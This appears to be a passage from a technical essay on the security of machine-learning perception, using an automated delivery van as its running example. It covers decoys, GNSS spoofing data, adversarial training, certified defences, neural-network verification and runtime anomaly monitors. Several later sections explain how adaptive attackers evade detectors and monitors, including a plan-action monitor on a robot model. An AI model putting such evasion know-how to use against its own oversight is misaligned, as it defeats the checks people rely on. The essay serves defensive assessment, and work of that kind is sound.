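A mannequin can also deceive both the software and its operator, if the software flags it as a target and the operator approves the strike. A drone wasted on the mannequin would prove that the decoy worked, but an analyst would need the drone's internal records to find out whether the software contributed to the error.

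The better-supported cases do not establish that a learned classifier was fooled. Berliner Zeitung reports that the steelmaker Metinvest had delivered 250 mock guns and radars to Ukraine's forces by August 2023. It also reports that Ukraine's air force commander later said Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and aircraft. His claim comes from one side in the war and leaves unclear how the Russians chose the targets. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones with its armed ones. Each carries a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar, and according to media reports they have made up half of some swarms. Defenders can use up expensive interceptors on them even if they suspect a trick, because ignoring an armed drone would be worse.

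Édouard Maurin, who described these drones in War on the Rocks, wants armies to direct deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. In January 2025 he deceived Russian soldiers with a fake radio call from a command post near Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed them leaving a bunker to investigate. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and notes that outsiders cannot observe what classifiers decide. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so this admission goes against his commercial interest and is more credible for that reason.

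He expects a new decoy to work best when it is first used, for an unknown but probably short time, because the other side retrains. The van's operator retrains monthly, so a new trick might work for several weeks after someone first notices it, and longer if nobody does.

### False positions in aviation

Satellite-navigation interference is much better documented. Most counts combine spoofing with jamming, which drowns out satellite signals so the receiver cannot determine its position.

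The Latvian figures below come from the state air navigation company, as reported in bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The Indian figures come from a minister's reply to parliament, reported in Zee News' *Airlines report 623 incidents of GPS spoofing in Delhi airspace during January-February* (2026). The Finnish figures are CNN's, as reported in Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). The airline association IATA published the rate of signal losses in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

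| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia, cases of interference | 820 | 1,276 | 379 in January–April |
| Finland, reports of interference | – | 1,704 | 421 in January–February |
| Delhi area, airline reports | – | 2,354 since November 2023 | 623 in January–February |
| IATA, GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 56.1 | 57.1 (provisional) | – |

Around Delhi, the monthly average more than tripled, from about 91 reports to about 312. But India's aviation regulator had introduced a procedure for real-time reporting in November 2025, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

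Latvian counts of GPS interference over a short period can be misleading. Jauns.lv's *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026) reported a fall from 176 cases in January 2025 to 73 in January 2026, but by the end of April the total was only 5% below the previous year's. February and March together must therefore have had nearly twice as many cases as a year earlier.

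IATA's rate of signal loss comes from data that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on pilots filing reports. The rate hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but was 43% higher in 2025 than in 2023. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), spoofing incidents grew by 193% compared with 2023. The two figures can both be right, because IATA's rate does not count false signals, and the association is still developing a way to detect spoofing in its flight data. Shipping has the same problem, which *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) dates to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine for both ships and aircraft. The article gives a figure only for aircraft, about 900 affected flights a day, which comes from a private tracking service.

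A false position spreads to many aircraft systems because they share one receiver. Boeing (2026) shows the receiver feeding the inertial navigation system, autopilot, flight management system, displays and the transponder that broadcasts the aircraft's position. The aircraft may then report a false position to air traffic control, show the wrong time and lose its data link with controllers. The terrain warning system may sound a pull-up warning at a safe altitude or, as IATA notes, give no warning when it should. Hunt reports that pilots sometimes switch off these warnings to silence false alarms, and that the president of an international pilots' federation fears pilots will stop trusting the warnings. The problem can persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

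Neither Boeing nor IATA identifies any of these systems as a machine-learning component. A false position can cause a wrong terrain warning whether or not the software uses machine learning. The aviation records are strong evidence that interference happens on a large scale, but they do not show how a learned detector responds to deception.

Evidence of physical harm is limited. Latvia's aviation authority says the interference does not endanger flights, because aircraft carry several navigation systems. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* quotes US accident investigators as saying that American military jamming covered the area when a small aircraft crashed fatally in New Mexico on 14 May 2026. Their preliminary report does not establish whether the jamming contributed to the crash, and the reported interference was jamming, not spoofing.

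The way false positions spread shows that the van's threat model is missing an assumption. The engineers recorded assumptions about the map of stop signs, but not that the van needs its correct position to use the map. False satellite signals could make the van look up the wrong street, where the map shows no stop sign. An attacker who also put stickers on the real sign might then defeat both the map and the camera. The engineers need to compare the satellite position with estimates from wheel rotation and recognised landmarks, and to test what the van does when these differ.

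### Who notices, and who reports

Reporting rules also affect the counts. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lets airlines choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the number of reports had become a burden. It still wants airlines to report every spoofing event. A fall in jamming reports may therefore mean only that more airlines have stopped sending them. Simon Innocent of Honeywell, which makes navigation systems, told Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that spoofing is believed to be 50 times more frequent than reported. He did not say how he got the figure, and his employer benefits from concern about spoofing.

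EASA also checks the positions that aircraft broadcast for signs of jamming and spoofing. Each broadcast includes a quality score from 0 to 11, and a large share of aircraft scoring below 7 in one area suggests jamming. Two successive positions that would require an impossible speed suggest spoofing. In the week to 25 November 2026, EASA's list of the most affected airspace had 43 regions, six of them marked for spoofing. Some of the other 37 may also have had spoofing, because a false position that drifts away slowly would not break the speed rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* that the US aviation authority does not continuously monitor aviation communications for jamming.

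Reported attacks also give a distorted success rate if people notice successes and failures at different rates. Let s be the true attack success rate, u the chance that a successful attack enters the record and v the chance that a failed one does. The recorded success rate is then

su / (su + (1 − s)v).

When a drone overlooks a striped truck, its owner has no record of the deception, but a truck that it detects may appear in a strike video. If half of such deceptions succeed, and 5% of the successes and 50% of the failures are recorded (u = 0.05, v = 0.5), the recorded success rate is only 9%. For the van, the bias probably runs the other way, because investigators look into crashes, not stickers that fail to fool the detector. If 5% of attacks succeed, and 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures are recorded (u = 0.9, v = 0.01), the recorded success rate is 83%. Military secrecy makes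 these biases even harder to correct. When asked about the striped trucks, Brave1 said that both sides were continuously adapting and declined to comment on specifics.

These records cover a war and civil aviation, so they cannot show how often anyone has deliberately attacked a commercial automated vehicle. Crash statistics alone would not be enough to work that out either. If a van brakes hard for a false obstacle and nothing hits it, there is no crash to report. If the van runs a stop sign because of a sticker on it, someone has to inspect the sign before the attacker removes the sticker. The van's operator could save the raw sensor data from every hard stop and every disagreement between camera and map, and send someone to the site the same day for a sample of them. That would still miss successful attacks that caused neither event.

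Even a complete record of past attacks would not be enough to predict an upper limit on future ones. Latvia had 26 cases of interference in 2022. If cases had been independent and their underlying rate constant, an analyst could have put that rate below about 36 a year at 95% confidence. The following year there were 342. A year with few attacks is no better a guide to the share of attacks, a, that the van will face.

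## Adversarial training and mathematical guarantees

Future attacks may differ from past ones, so the van's engineers want a detector that resists attacks nobody has tried yet. They can train it on attacked images, or use a method that proves certain changes to an image cannot alter the detector's answer. Either way, they have to define what the attacker may change, which is the set A(x) from the definition of worst-case risk.

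### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ the average of [max over x′ in A(x) of L(h_θ(x′), y)],

where L is the loss and y is the right answer for x. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so the training software approximates it. It changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, keeps the result within A(x), and then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed image. With ten such steps, each training example takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

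The search may stop at a bad input and miss a worse one, so the trained detector can still fail on changes within A(x). Its training may not help at all against changes outside A(x). The repaired Go programs likewise lost to attackers they had not trained against.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the limit is 4, and people would hardly notice either change.

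The table shows the most robust network for each collection. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results are from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet result and the last column are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, without an attack |
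|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training cuts the attack success rate from 100% to about 21%, which is still far too high for a stop sign that somebody can attack repeatedly.

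Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on inputs that haven't been attacked. Part of the gap in the table is there because the best ordinary networks use stronger designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With a loss of this size, the delivery van would misread many more signs when nobody is attacking it.

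Larger networks may narrow the gap. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. The leaderboard data Bunzel used do not include this result. A network of that size would be hard to run on every frame in a moving van.

### How weak defences passed their tests

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by adding a random or jagged processing step, without removing the inputs that the network gets wrong. The attack then fails and the defence looks strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and developed attacks that overcame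 it.

Researchers responded by asking inventors to attack their own defences adaptively, but that was not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated.

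RobustBench argues more optimistically that a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard accepts only certain kinds of network. It also publishes lower figures when somebody finds a better attack, so readers can check how accurate the fixed set's estimates are.

*MeanSparse*, for example, modifies networks that have already gone through adversarial training. The 2024 paper claimed records of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, but adaptive attacks later reduced these to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below the previous records. The ImageNet network in the table uses the same modification, and its 62.12% was measured with the fixed attacks, so it may also be a little too high.

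Another CIFAR-10 network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused attacks designed for the network it was based on. Four published defences near the bottom of the list score between 0% and 1.35%. Better attacks have so far lowered the scores of the leading networks, which rely on adversarial training, by a few percentage points, but have reduced the scores of some other defences to nearly zero.

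Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness even to small changes as "largely unsolved". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence for systems that process both images and text satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

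An attack can only show that a network is worse than somebody hoped. A proof works from the other side, so for any fixed A(x)

proven accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any known attack.

One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading network is far more accurate, but its 73.71% accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

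### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for a network of any size. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on each copy. The final answer is the class the network outputs most often.

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The noisy copies of the shifted image overlap with those of the original, so the vote cannot change abruptly. In the worst case, the winning class's probability falls to

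Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This worst case occurs when a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning class from the others, and the attacker moves straight towards the others. The class keeps more than half of the votes as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. To show that p is at least 0.99, engineers can use the 3/n rule, which requires 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer. They can then be 95% confident that no attack within the radius can change the vote's result.

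The radius is small compared with a sticker. Suppose somebody adds a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes all three colour values of each pixel by 0.5. Its size in the same measure is

√(50 × 50 × 3 × 0.5²) = √1,875 ≈ 43,

or about 37 times the certified radius. A radius of 1.16 would cover the same change in only five colour values, which is less than two pixels. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the six million values of a high-definition frame, each could move by only about an eighth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

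Extra votes would hardly help, since the radius would rise only to about 2.0 even if 100,000 copies all got the same answer. More noise would increase the radius, but to reach 43 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be almost 19 times the full range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the image. The guarantee therefore does not cover the patch, although the patch might still fail to fool the detector.

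### Guarantees against stickers

A guarantee against patches needs a different A(x), in which the attacker can change a small area as much as they like but must leave the rest alone. One method shows the network only a narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and lets the strips vote. If a patch is m pixels wide and each strip is s pixels wide, the patch touches at most m + s − 1 strips. As in the vote over partitions of training data, each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, so the answer is safe if

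votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2(m + s − 1).

For example, an image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips if those at the edge wrap around. With strips 20 pixels wide, a 50-pixel patch touches at most 69. If 190 strips vote for "stop sign" and 25 for "speed limit", the worst patch can change the result to 121 against 94, so "stop sign" still wins. This guarantee holds whatever the patch's colours, so it can cover the patch that was 37 times too large for randomised smoothing.

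The guarantee depends on the number of patches. Four well-separated stickers, each ten pixels wide, cover less than a fifth of the area of the large patch but can touch 4 × 29 = 116 strips. The winning class would then need a lead of more than 232 votes, which is impossible with 224 strips. The road-sign experiment mentioned at the start used several black and white stickers. A narrow strip also shows little of a sign, so the vote will probably be less accurate on ordinary streets than a network that uses the whole image.

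The van's detector also has to find the sign before classifying it. A guarantee about the label "stop sign" does not help if a patch prevents the detector from drawing a box around the sign, so the engineers would need a separate guarantee that the detector still draws the box.

### Proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted input makes a network violate a precisely stated property. A standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of decisions. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and scores five options: do nothing, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right or turn strongly right.

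Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit is either on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Verification tools calculate limits on each unit's output and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so adding their limits gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. If the tool treats x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, one term is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds.

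In 2017, Stanford researchers used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One was that a network should never advise doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated limits of distance and speed. Proofs of this property cover every combination of inputs within those limits, including those never simulated.

Today's tools are tested on much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list test problems that include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. A tool cannot necessarily solve every problem for a listed network, and it scores nothing for a problem if it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.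 Difficulty also depends on the property, because a larger A(x) usually lets more units switch on or off.

Proofs for image classifiers normally cover much less than those for ACAS Xu. An engineer can describe "another aircraft straight ahead" by giving ranges for five numbers, but ranges for six million colour values can't describe every image of a stop sign. A typical image problem in the competition is therefore to determine whether the classifier's answer stays the same within a small distance of one given image, and each proof covers only the surroundings of that image.

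The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even a correct tool usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different hardware or software can round differently. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules because the old ones could have allowed them to accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. If the van runs a compressed version of its detector on a special chip, the engineers have to show that the proof also applies to that version.

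### What a proof adds to the assurance case

The measure of evidence from *Assurance 2.0* makes the advantage of a proof clear. If the verification tool is sound, it cannot produce a proof of a false claim, so P(e | not c) is zero and the measure is

(P(e | c) − 0) / (P(e | c) + 0) = 1.

An adaptive attacker cannot lower this value by studying the method, whereas evidence from attack tests becomes weaker as soon as somebody invents a better attack.

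However, the proof supports only the exact claim it proves. Suppose the claim we want to support is "no sticker can make version 14 misread this sign", but the proof covers only tiny changes to every colour value. To use made-up figures, a detector that resists stickers might have such a proof with probability 0.8, and a vulnerable one with probability 0.7. The measure then falls to about 0.07.

The engineers can use proofs for single images to estimate risk across the whole town. If 9,000 of 10,000 representative images have both a proof and a correct answer, the worst-case risk for that A(x) is at most about 10%. Like an ordinary test result, this estimate holds only for version 14 and for streets like those sampled. Rerunning the tool on version 15 is easier to automate than a new series of track tests.

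A proof about one component also cannot make up for false inputs. The ACAS Xu networks may react correctly to the distances they receive and still steer an aircraft into danger if somebody has falsified those distances. The assurance case therefore needs a separate argument that A(x) contains everything the attacker in the threat model can do.

### Do small changes matter to real attackers?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual A(x) does not describe a real attacker. They identified more than fifty papers that use much the same rules, in which an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example.

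An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues add that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

They also tested what was then the best defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the defended network misclassified every image. In another test, they drew lines across the images at random angles. They needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error, and no knowledge of the network's internals.

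They also object to the loss of ordinary accuracy. An attacker can wait for an unaltered image that the network misclassifies, and a defence that causes more ordinary errors makes this easier. In the table above, the most robust ImageNet network misclassifies 21% of unaltered photographs, compared with 9% for the best ordinary network.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He pointed out that an error matters more to security if an attacker can find it easily and repeat it reliably, even if such errors make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. In his view, developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks.

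That comparison is easy to calculate. Let c₀ be the ordinary network's accuracy without an attack, and assume it fails whenever somebody attacks. Let c₁ be the robust network's accuracy without an attack and r₁ its accuracy under attack. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacks, a, satisfies

a > (c₀ − c₁) / (c₀ − c₁ + r₁).

With the ImageNet figures from the table, attacks would have to make up more than 16% of all images for adversarial training to reduce the total number of errors. For CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 7%. In the earlier example, one encounter in 10,000 was an attack, so on either set of figures adversarial training would cause far more errors than it prevented. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker can choose the junction where an error does the most damage.

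Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the research differently in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agree that the usual rules are "highly limited", but value their precision, which lets others test and refute claims. They also think a network that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Rando and colleagues similarly call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

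That inference is sound for an attacker who can alter the image file, because anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is weaker for an attacker who can attach a sticker in the street but cannot alter every pixel in the camera's image. Most of the sticker attacks on commercial cars failed, although those cars would probably not all have resisted tiny changes to every pixel.

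For the van, the objection from Gilmer and colleagues is stronger than the replies. A certified radius of 1.16 covers none of the attacks on signs in the threat model, and adversarial training against changes of 8 in 255 may not help against them. A patch guarantee comes closer to covering them because the engineers can express its limits in physical terms, for example one sticker, at most ten centimetres wide, seen from less than 20 metres. They can check on a test track how many pixels such a sticker covers and record the limit as an assumption. If somebody publishes an attack with two stickers, the operator knows which claim to suspend. The map of known stop signs protects the van even if somebody puts a bag over the sign, which no guarantee about the image can do.

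## Anomaly detection at runtime

Proofs and track tests cover attacks that the van's engineers defined before release. The engineers can install runtime monitors to catch other attacks on the road. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, that correct labels are often unavailable once a system is in use, so monitors must rely on indirect signs. Each monitor compares the detector's inputs, outputs or internal states with some reference, and it misses any attack that does not affect that comparison.

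### Five kinds of comparison

One kind of monitor compares an input with the training data. *Provable Adversarial Detection* describes a standard version, the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for each image. Let φ(x) be those numbers for image x, μ_c their average over the clean training images of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they normally vary, separately and together. The distance is

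D(x) = min over c of √[(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)],

and the monitor raises an alarm when D(x) is too large. Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, which vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with one of 0.1. An image that differs from the average stop sign by 2 in the first number has a distance of 2. One that differs by only 1 in the second number has a distance of 10 and looks far more suspicious.

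Other monitors of this kind check simple properties such as brightness, or use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unfamiliar.

A monitor can also compare a measurement with what a motion model predicted. The van's object database estimates where each object is heading, which gives a predicted measurement ẑ for the next scan. Engineers call the difference between the actual measurement z and the prediction the innovation, ν = z − ẑ. Let S be the covariance they expect ν to have, given the sensor's noise and the uncertainty of the prediction. The normalised innovation test raises an alarm when

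νᵀS⁻¹ν > threshold.

For a single number such as distance, the left side is ν²/S. If the database predicts that the car ahead will be 18.8 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the LiDAR measures 20 metres, the result is 1.2²/0.3² = 16. With normally distributed errors, genuine measurements give a result above 10.8 about once in 1,000 times. A threshold of 10.8 would therefore flag this measurement. The test works best against sudden jumps. It may miss a false position that drifts slowly, because each prediction starts from an estimate that the attack has already shifted.

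Comparing two sensors avoids that weakness if the attacker can reach only one of them. The van's engineers already planned to count LiDAR objects that no other sensor confirms, and to count junctions where the camera and map disagree. An inertial unit, which measures the van's acceleration and rotation, is a useful addition because false light pulses and false satellite signals do not affect it. It is reliable only for short periods because its small errors add up.

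Some sensors, such as LiDARs with pulse authentication, can check replies against a secret challenge. If the LiDAR chooses among 16 equally likely gaps between paired pulses and an attacker has to guess the gap for each point, about 31 points of a 500-point phantom pass the check. The check does not stop mirrors or removal attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) regards randomised pulses as effective against injected points, but leaves attacks that relay a signal to future work. A satellite receiver cannot issue a challenge because it only receives signals.

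The remaining kind compares a sequence of queries with normal use to detect whether somebody is probing the detector. The nearest tested example is the tool in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), which searches everything a model has processed for similar inputs that received very different outputs. It found such pairs in every robustness experiment, though robust training made them rarer. A pair shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that anyone is attacking it. The search also needs a lot of memory. The team used a machine with 256 GB for images of 150,000 numbers each, and one frame from the van's camera has six million.

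The table shows which of the three routes each comparison could reveal.

| What the monitor compares | False sensor signals | Decoys | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with training data | Crude phantoms | Unfamiliar objects and patterns | Odd recordings before training, but often not the trigger afterwards |
| Measurement with predicted motion | Sudden jumps | Rarely, because a real object moves normally | No |
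| One sensor with another | Yes, unless the attacker fools both | Patterns that affect one sensor, but not a solid dummy | A trigger that affects only one sensor's detector |
| Reply with secret challenge | Injected pulses, but not mirrors | No | No |
| Queries with normal use | Only if the attacker rehearses on the operator's system | Only if the attacker rehearses on the operator's system | Only if the attacker rehearses on the operator's system |

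Someone who tests attacks on a substitute model never sends the operator a query, so the last comparison protects an online service better than a van.

### Why an attack can look normal

In the benchmark of nine LiDAR detectors, the phantoms consisted of points copied from real cars, so comparing them with ordinary training data would reveal little. If a phantom also moves like a car, its innovations (the differences between the tracker's predictions and the measurements) stay small. Comparing the LiDAR with the camera can still reveal the phantom if the camera shows an empty road.

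Backdoors are even harder to detect because the trigger was in the training data, which makes a stop sign with the attacker's yellow sticker a familiar input. The detector has learned to classify it as a speed-limit sign, so its internal activations may be close to the average for speed-limit signs. If engineers calculated the monitor's averages and covariance from the same poisoned data, the attacker's images also helped define what counts as normal. Using protected recordings instead avoids this problem, but the detector will still misclassify signs that carry the trigger. The motion model and the secret challenge cannot help, because the sign is real and the sensors work correctly.

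Researchers disagree on whether adversarial inputs count as anomalies. Naveed and colleagues include malicious inputs in out-of-distribution data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats them as inputs within the training distribution on which the model still fails. A monitor that a supplier says "detects out-of-distribution inputs" may therefore not detect attacks, and a reviewer has to check what the supplier tested.

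### Tests on natural anomalies

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, which its developers built and tested entirely in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents its complete safety case. A radar reports an object on a collision course, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an autoencoder rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. An alarm from the autoencoder cancels braking, because it is meant to prevent sudden stops for objects such as cones and pyramids.

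On independent verification images, the monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 among 158,066 images. Without it, the system would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. But missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 among 92,592 images, or from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still within the 7% limit.

The monitor caused 2,762 more misses across the full set, and 2,546 of them were images of the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The autoencoder was trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, so his appearance was probably too unfamiliar. A van should brake for rare cases such as a person in unusual clothing. An attacker could also cancel the braking by making a pedestrian look strange enough.

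The developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than ten metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 encounters with simple shapes. The scenes were few and scripted, and none included an attacker.

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a detector that finds runways in images for landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within approved limits, another checked four image statistics, including brightness and saturation, and the third checked the detector's internal values. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

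| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 22.8% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Image statistics | 20.3% | 19.1% | 18.8% |
| Internal values | 19.8% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| All three | 48.0% | 40.8% | 39.0% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors, and only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than that. The position monitor is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions, whether or not the detector makes a mistake. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the combined loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

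High detection rates can hide the same problem. On images with a medium defocus blur, the monitor of image statistics caught every error only because it rejected every image. On images with a medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

Results also vary with the kind of disturbance. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on brain-activity recordings. The method did better than comparable ones on three kinds of disturbance but worse than random guessing on another. A team that tested only the first three would have missed this failure. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that many propose architectures or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic use.

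### Tests with an attacker

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that standard comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors leave out adversarial inputs, and that these inputs are difficult for such detectors to identify. When researchers do include an attacker, the result depends heavily on whether the attacker takes the monitor into account.

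Nagata and colleagues attacked systems that locate a vehicle by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones. In simulations with the attacker at 100 places along each of three courses, false points shifted the estimated position by at least three metres in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for an earlier attack. The new attack also succeeded in nearly every indoor trial with real equipment.

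The detector in the ISD-SLAM defence compares the direction and speed of travel estimated from the LiDAR with those from inertial sensors. It adds up the weighted differences and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The detector was tuned on one course and tested on others. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 96%, and its recall, the share of attack-induced errors it caught, was 97%.

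These results are good, but the detection tests took place in simulation against an attacker who ignored the detector. Smaller shifts may also matter, since the paper cites an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres could take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road. A threshold low enough to catch such a shift would probably cause more false alarms. Nagata and colleagues also say the best weights are hard to find when the route is unknown, which is less of a problem for a van that serves the same streets every day.

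*AD²* (2026) tests a detector for false signals injected into driving cameras, again in simulation and against attackers who do not know about the detector. It argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid interference. This is plausible, but nobody can quantify the difficulty without trying such an attack.

Three studies of other systems did test adaptive attackers:

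- *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used heavily altered images to which a classifier still gave the original label. The Mahalanobis detector caught 100% of them when the attacker ignored it and none once the attacker adapted. The attack on the classifier remained at least 99% successful.
- *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied a robot model that writes a plan before it acts, with a monitor that checks whether plan and action match. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught every instance of one fixed attack but only 1.7% of an adaptive one.
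- *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a classifier's decision stays the same when the image changes slightly. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a medium-sized attack, the score was 0.80 against an unaware attacker and 0.09 against an adaptive one.

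A score of 0.09 means attacked images usually looked more normal than clean ones. Reversing the monitor would catch that attack, but the attacker could then adapt again. In this experiment, however, the attacker could rarely evade the monitor and fool the classifier at the same time. The paper did not test stronger attacks and does not claim robustness.

For the robot monitor, the absence of an alarm supports the claim "this plan is not under attack" when the attack is fixed, but not when it is adaptive. With the absence of an alarm as the evidence, the measure from *Assurance 2.0* is (0.95 − 0)/(0.95 + 0) = 1 against the fixed attack and (0.95 − 0.983)/(0.95 + 0.983), or about −0.02, against the adaptive attack.

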